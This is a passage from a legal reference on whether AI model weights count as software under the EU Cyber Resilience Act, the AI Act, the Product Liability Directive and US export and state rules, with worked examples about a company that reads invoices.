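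| IT infrastructure, such as code repositories and signing keys | No duty to report | Must report those affecting that infrastructure |
| Engineering as well, such as developers or release management | Must report those it becomes aware of | Must report those affecting its infrastructure |

A laboratory that trains a model is involved in its development, so if it is a steward, the bottom row applies to it. A steward with no duty to report should still pass what it learns to the maintainers and consider reporting voluntarily.

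Manufacturers have had to report since September 2026, and OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) addresses what that date means for open-source maintainers and stewards. The stewards' own duty comes from Article 24(3), which applies from 11 December 2027, so on the Act's wording it should start later than the manufacturers' duty. Until then, the September date affects stewards mainly through manufacturers, who may contact them with questions while investigating an attack.

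Article 24 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does not require a steward to assess risks, draw up a software bill of materials, set a support period or repair anything. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that stewards may not put the CE marking on the software they support. The Act exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement, but an authority can still require them to correct a failure to meet their duties.

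The invoice company therefore shouldn't expect a steward to send it corrected weights, but it could reasonably expect a documented way to report a backdoor and an explanation of how the developer handles such reports. This would still be an improvement on the public discussion boards that many model pages offer. A sensible policy might also commit the developer to marking affected versions and warning people who have built other models on them, though the Act doesn't specify this.

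### Voluntary attestations

Article 25 lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software against some or all of the Act's requirements. The programmes are meant to help manufacturers with due diligence. According to the preamble, developers, manufacturers, users and public bodies could all start or finance an assessment.

An attestation under Article 25 could save companies that build on a popular base model a great deal of repeated work. If 200 companies use the same model, they could jointly pay for one thorough examination, which a company with two machine-learning engineers could not afford alone. The examination would cover only the published version, so each company would still have to test what its own fine-tuning had changed. If weights aren't software, the attestation could cover the inference engine but not the model, which is where the companies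 most need help.

No such programme existed by June 2026. Minutes from the European Commission expert group's meeting that month describe the attestation framework as a priority within the EU's new open-source strategy. The Commission was waiting for a final report from a contractor, Null Point Studio, before deciding on next steps.

### Five publishers

The table applies these rules to five publishers, assuming that each uses a free licence and that published weights count as openly shared source code.

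| Publisher | If weights are software | If weights are not software |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratory that publishes weights | Steward if it keeps supporting the model for commercial use, otherwise outside the Act | Outside for the weights, possibly a steward for code |
| Company that gives weights away and sells API access | Probably a steward for the weights | Outside for the weights, possibly a steward or manufacturer for code |
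| Individual who uploads a modified model for free | Outside | Outside |
| Model hub | Outside for models it only hosts | The same |
| Foundation that maintains an inference engine | Steward for the engine | The same |

**The non-profit laboratory** is not a manufacturer, even if it makes money from the model, provided that it spends all its earnings after costs on its non-profit goals. The draft guidance gives the example of a non-profit's browser that earns money from search-engine partnerships but does not count as being on the market. This protection covers only open-source software, so a laboratory whose licence bans certain uses may lose it.

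Whether the laboratory is a steward depends on what it does after publication. If it releases a model alongside a research paper and then moves on to other work, it has no duties because it gives no sustained support, even though the files stay online and companies may use them for years. It is a steward if it releases corrected versions, answers questions from businesses and promotes the model as a basis for products. Cases between these two are less clear, partly because a licence that permits commercial use doesn't prove that the laboratory intended such use.

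If weights aren't software, the laboratory has no duties for them. It can still be a steward for any training scripts or custom network code that it publishes and maintains. The policy would then cover a few hundred lines of Python and could legally leave out the model.

A company that releases free weights and sells API access is harder to classify. Orrick reports that under the final guidance, a legal person that offers free and paid versions of the same software is subject to a steward's duties for the free one. If weights are software, a company that publishes a free model and sells an improved version for download is clearly the steward of the free version and the manufacturer of the paid one. But a model that customers only reach remotely is a service and not a product, so selling API access does not make the company a manufacturer. Its position on the free weights then depends on the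 general definition of a steward.

Free weights shouldn't count as a commercial product, even though the company may well release them to attract developers who will later pay for its API, and so monetise a service through them. Users of the VPN program and the marketplace app pay through the free software itself, whereas a person who runs the weights on their own computer has no need to deal with the company again. The draft guidance also includes a company that sells an operating system and publishes free libraries for its users. The libraries presumably help to sell the operating system, yet the Commission considered the company their steward, and the same reasoning should apply to free weights that bring a commercial benefit elsewhere in the business.

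If the company also publishes a free, open-source client whose purpose is to send requests to the paid API, that client is very similar to the VPN program. The company could then be the manufacturer of the client, which might be 2 MB, and only the steward of a 140 GB model. If weights aren't software, the company might have duties only for the client.

The invoice company could become a steward too if it published its fine-tuned weights under Apache 2.0 and continued to sell the app. Under the draft guidance, a company is the steward of a component that it develops for its own products, publishes separately without monetising, and actively maintains. The invoice company would be the manufacturer of the app and, if weights are software, the steward of the weights inside it. Publishing the weights wouldn't reduce its duties for the app.

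An individual who uploads a fine-tuned or compressed model for free is outside the Act, regardless of how weights are classified. Donations don't change this unless they amount to a price. Under the draft guidance, individuals could also charge for support bundled with the software and stay outside the Act, as long as the fee only covered actual costs, including reasonable living expenses. A person who substantially changes someone else's product can become its manufacturer, but only by making the result available on the market, which a free upload of this kind doesn't do.

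If weights are software, the same person selling the file would be the manufacturer of a product. Otherwise, they would have no duties under the Act for a bare weight file. An engineer who uploads a model to their employer's account as part of their job is publishing it for the company, and a company can be a steward.

Small companies find volunteers' compressed copies of models convenient because the copies run on ordinary office computers. Nobody upstream owes a legal duty to a company that uses one, even if the original model has a conscientious steward.

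**A model hub** has no duties for the models it merely hosts. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository or collaboration platform doesn't by itself make it available on the market. In its draft guidance, the Commission likewise assigned no obligations to a public package repository for a library that an individual uploaded.

The preamble complicates this a little, because it lists hosting and managing collaboration platforms among the forms of sustained support that stewards give. But a steward has to support specific products and ensure their viability, and a site with 2.7 million models does neither for most of them. The draft guidance applies similar reasoning to foundations, which may be stewards for some of the projects they host and have no duties for the others.

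The hub may be the steward of software it publishes itself, such as a library for loading models, or the manufacturer if it makes money through that software. The same applies to compressed versions of popular models that its own staff prepare and maintain, provided weights count as software. A hub that sold downloads of other people's software would be supplying it commercially and could become a distributor. Distributors must check, for instance, that a product carries the CE marking.

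**The foundation** is the easiest case because an inference engine is code. The foundation is the engine's steward if the engine is open source, companies build it into their products, and the foundation supports it over the long term. Companies that lend developers to the foundation don't become responsible for the engine, because they don't control its releases.

How much the foundation has to report depends on the work it does. Suppose attackers exploit a bug like the one in llama.cpp that let a malformed model file overwrite memory. If the foundation employs the engine's developers, it must report the exploitation once it becomes aware of it. If it only runs the servers, it has to report an intruder who breaks into the build system, but not the exploited bug. If it only owns the trademark and organises a yearly conference, it has to report neither.

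These cases leave the invoice company with uneven support. Its inference engine probably has a steward with a written security policy, but the weights, which determine whose account number appears on a payment, might come from a volunteer or from a laboratory that no longer maintains them.

### Objections from open-source and industry groups

Open-source organisations generally welcomed the steward role as better than being treated as manufacturers, but they dispute some of the assumptions behind it. In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, on the Eclipse Foundation's blog, Rybczynska (2025) objects that the law assumes stewards impose policies on projects. Many projects write their own security policies, and the steward only provides coordination and infrastructure. Such a steward would most naturally adopt and document what the project already does. Open-weight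 models may fit the law's assumption better than most open-source programs do, because a single organisation usually trains the model and decides when to release it.

The ORC Working Group, an open-source industry group, wrote a white paper to help stewards. heise, a German technology news site, reports that the paper does not settle how to choose a market surveillance authority in complex cases. One such case might be an American foundation whose developers live in nine EU countries. The group also believes that most open-source projects have no steward. It sent the Commission comments on the draft guidance, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* announced a second version of the white paper that takes account of the draft, including its rules on sustained support and on organisations with more than one role.

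Industry's main unresolved complaint concerns incidental support. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted the Commission to confirm that an organisation that helps a project only occasionally is not its steward, and reports that the final guidance doesn't do so. The words "systematically" and "on a sustained basis" in Article 3(14) already favour the coalition's view. But the guidance's rule on free and paid versions, as Orrick summarises it, contains no such limit. A company that publishes a small free model once, never updates it and sells a larger one could be a steward under that rule but not under Article 3(14). The guidance isn't binding, so the company would have the better argument in court. Stewards are also exempt from fines, so the company risks little by waiting for an authority to raise the matter.

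The procedure is also somewhat unclear. At the June meeting, members of the Commission's expert group asked which reporting channels stewards could use and whether they could report to ENISA. The agency demonstrated a workflow on its new reporting platform for manufacturers "(or steward)", but the minutes list stewards' use of the platform as a topic for further discussion.

Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unready for its deadline. Many of them are probably volunteers with no duties under the Act. A small laboratory that doesn't know it is a steward is a bigger problem, since manufacturers may rely on it to have a security policy.

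None of these groups appears to have asked the Commission publicly whether an open-weight model can be open-source software under Article 3(48). The Commission may be able to address this in separate guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act. In June, it tentatively aimed to adopt that guidance by the end of 2026. *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that scope and definitions were among participants' first questions. By June, however, the Commission described the work as covering matters such as security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. The ORC Working Group may address the question first. *ORC Monthly* (Giacomoni, 2026) lists a white paper on AI and the Cyber Resilience Act among the documents the group was discussing after its October conference.

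## How other laws classify weights

A company can't assume that other laws classify its weights the same way the Cyber Resilience Act does. The EU's AI Act mentions weights explicitly and treats a model as a component regardless of what it consists of. EU product liability law distinguishes software from information, and an American export rule classified certain weights as "technology", a separate category from software. These classifications serve different purposes, so the same file can have several at once.

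### Models and parameters in the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to recital 97, a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system by itself, because it needs further parts such as a user interface. The invoice app is therefore an AI system, and its fine-tuned model is a component of it. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, which accepts only software or hardware as a component, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to show that weights are code before treating them as part of the system.

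How a model reaches its users also matters less under the AI Act than under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and the recital mentions downloads, physical copies and programming interfaces (APIs). A developer that offers its model only through an API can therefore have duties under the AI Act, although the Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover such a service.

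Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if its developer publishes the "parameters, including the weights", and information about the architecture and use. Parameters include more than weights. If the two-weight model from the start of this reference also added a constant of 0.1 to its sum, that constant would be a parameter, but engineers would call it a bias rather than a weight. A developer who published every weight but kept the biases secret would therefore not qualify for the exemption.

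The exemption in Article 53(2) of the AI Act largely settles what a developer has to share for a model to count as open under that Act. The training code and data can stay private. A lawyer could cite the exemption to argue that published weights are also enough under the Cyber Resilience Act, but only by analogy, since the Cyber Resilience Act requires openly shared source code and Article 53(2) doesn't.

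The AI Act's preamble also weakens the argument that recital 17 of the Cyber Resilience Act deliberately separates software from data. Recital 102 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted a few months earlier, contains almost the same sentence, but with "including models" after "software and data". Drafters seem to have reused "software and data" as a stock phrase. Even with "including models" added, the wording leaves open whether a model is software, data or a mixture.

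### Poisoned models and stolen ones

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. It lists data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and model poisoning, which it describes as the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". The invoice company's base model is such a component. On the literal reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, the duty of due diligence over components might not extend to that model. Article 15 would cover it whether or not weights count as code, but only if the app were a high-risk system, which an ordinary invoice reader is not.

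Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the preamble mentions securing the weights as one way to prevent theft and leaks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of the devices that store an unreleased model's parameters, encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and restrict which people and programs can access them.

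These commitments last until the developer deletes the parameters or lets anyone download them. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. These limits make sense for preventing theft, because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download it or a better one. But the commitments do little for the invoice company, which worries about altered copies of a public file. Article 55 itself still applies after release, so a provider of a very large open-weight model could reasonably treat signing its files as part of adequate protection.

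### Products under both EU laws

If the invoice company built a second app that reads payslips and scores loan applicants, it would face two sets of cybersecurity requirements for the same weights. The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the installable app is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a provision of the Cyber Resilience Act, reduces the duplication. Such a product is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 on three conditions:

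- the product meets the requirements for its design in Part I of Annex I;
- the manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities in Part II;
- the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the last condition, the company has to show what it did about attacks on the model itself, such as a poisoned base model or a payslip designed to produce a high score. Article 12 doesn't cover accuracy and robustness, so the company has to meet those parts of Article 15 separately. It would normally follow the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure for both laws, except for some products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical.

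In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies nine days later, on 11 December 2027, along with most of that law. A company that launched its loan app between those dates would have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the AI Act's duties start on 2 August 2028, so these manufacturers will have dealt with the Cyber Resilience Act first and can reuse the work.

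Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products that fall under both that law and the AI Act. A loan-scoring service that customers reach only through a website is not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so its provider has to rely on the AI Act alone. The seller of a bare weight file could not use Article 12 either, even if weights were software, because a model on its own is not an AI system.

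The European Commission plans to publish question-and-answer guidance on how the two laws fit together. It presented a draft to its expert group and members of the EU's AI Board on 20 May 2026 and took written comments until 3 June, according to the group's June minutes. The Commission had a tentative end-of-year target, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. It built the document around questions from stakeholders, so the guidance may not mention weights unless somebody asked about them.

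An answer could also appear in the Commission's FAQ on the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Commission told the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group that guidance and FAQs have in principle equal authority. The group's *CRA FAQ* site lists the latest version of the Commission's FAQ as 1.4, dated 4 September 2026, with 77 questions.

### Product liability

Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It works through national laws and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over a network. The preamble also states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books or the "mere source code" of software, is not a product.

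Weights inside an app are easy to classify as a component, which the directive defines as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects with it. If a robot lawnmower runs over someone's foot because its fine-tuned vision model mistook the foot for grass, the lawnmower is defective, and its manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the weights are data.

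A weight file sold separately is harder to classify. Like an e-book, it is only content until another program opens it, but people use e-books by reading them. The Court of Justice relied on something close to that distinction in *Krone* (2021), under the previous directive. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of the intended minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Weights cause harm when an engine runs them, rather than when a person reads and follows them, and the new preamble gives damage through "execution" as a reason for including software.

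The directive lists digital manufacturing files, such as the design that a 3D printer follows, as products because a machine turns the information in them into an object. This also gives some support for treating weights as products. But the legislators could have listed weights too and did not, which supports the opposite reading. On balance, weights seem more likely to count as a product under the directive than under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the directive does not define software as "computer code".

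The label "source code" would have opposite effects under the two laws. A developer of open weights may want to call them source code under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a steward's lighter duties apply only if the source is shared. Under the directive, the same label might exclude the weights from product liability. A court could avoid this odd result by limiting the exclusion to code as text that programmers read, and treating code supplied to be run as software.

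The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is still liable for defects the software causes in that product. The invoice company, not the volunteer who published its base model, would therefore be liable for a backdoor in that model.

In practice, the invoice company faces little risk of liability under this directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. A business that pays €40,000 into a stranger's account has suffered a purely financial loss, so it would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

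### American definitions

American law has defined weights more directly. Executive Order 14110, which led to SP 800-218A and has since been revoked, defined a model weight as a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs. The definition does not use the words "code", "software" or "data". They were unnecessary because the order used the term mainly to require developers of very large models to report who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and to commission a study of openly available weights.

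California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses a similar definition. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers of these models must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Neither the invoice company nor its upstream developer is likely to come near the 10²⁶ threshold.

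### An export control on weights

The clearest American classification came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added certain weights to the Commerce Control List under the number 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to A for equipment or D for software. US export regulations define software as programs, or sequences of instructions, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Weights fit the definition of technology more easily.

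This is close to the literal reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, but with the opposite consequence. If weights are information and not code, the European law would not cover a bare weight file, whereas the American list controls information as well as programs. The preamble to the export rule calls AI models "software programs" that carry out a series of mathematical operations. The agency seems to have seen the whole model as a program and its weights as valuable information inside it.

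The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to count them. A layer that connects every input to every output has one weight for each connection, say N in total. Running the layer on one example takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about another 4N. Training on D examples therefore takes:

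6 × N × D operations

The two-weight model needs 12 operations per example. For a language model, each piece of text counts as an example. If the invoice company fine-tunes a model with 800 million weights on 50,000 invoices, each about 1,000 pieces long, it needs roughly:

6 × 800 million × 50 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The rule's threshold was over 400 million times higher. The company's weights would have been exempt anyway, because the rule excluded published weights and models derived from them with limited further training. The limit was 25% of the training operations or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. Similarly, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the base model had been trained on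 10 trillion pieces of text, the invoice company's fine-tuning would use about 1/200,000 of that computation.

Other details of the rule reflect its purpose of stopping rival states and terrorists from obtaining the most capable models. It didn't restrict access through an API, where the user never receives the weights. It excluded closed models that were less capable than the best published one, much as the European Code of Practice does. A developer couldn't avoid the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data and, if that model's weights were secret, the operations that trained it.

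The rule defined parameters as values "learned during training". GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of its Breakout network directly, so they would not have been parameters under the rule, and the training count would have been zero. That network is too small to threaten national security, but if AI models learn to write or edit the weights of much larger networks, definitions like this one and California's will exclude some networks that Executive Order 14110 would have covered.

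The classification never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which focuses on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that rent out computing power, formally ended the classification on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes 4E091, and the firm's list of changes includes no replacement category for weights.

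The Commerce Department has restricted models without classifying their weights in a general rule. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes a directive of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting two Claude models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July.

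Those users had only remote access and never received the weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS historically did not treat foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided that they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The June directive is hard to reconcile with that position. If access alone can be an export, it matters much less whether weights are software or technology.

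Any future licensing system for weights may also raise a First Amendment question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The export regulations still state that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity", not its informational value. Weights are functional too, but people can hardly read them, so the argument that they express ideas is weaker than it was for source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

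### The labels side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Label for weights | What the label is for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Part of a model's parameters | Reducing paperwork for open models | Applies since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Pre-trained components, when used in further training | Protecting high-risk systems from poisoning | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
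| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Part of the model, or its parameters | Preventing theft and leaks of the most capable models | Article applies since August 2025; code is voluntary |
| Product Liability Directive | A component inside a product; unsettled for a separate file | Compensating injured people | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Numerical parameters | Reporting and research | Revoked in January 2025 |
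| California's SB 53 | Numerical parameters that training adjusts | Security plans for unreleased weights | In effect since January 2026 |
| US export category 4E091 | Technology | Licensing exports of the largest closed models | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
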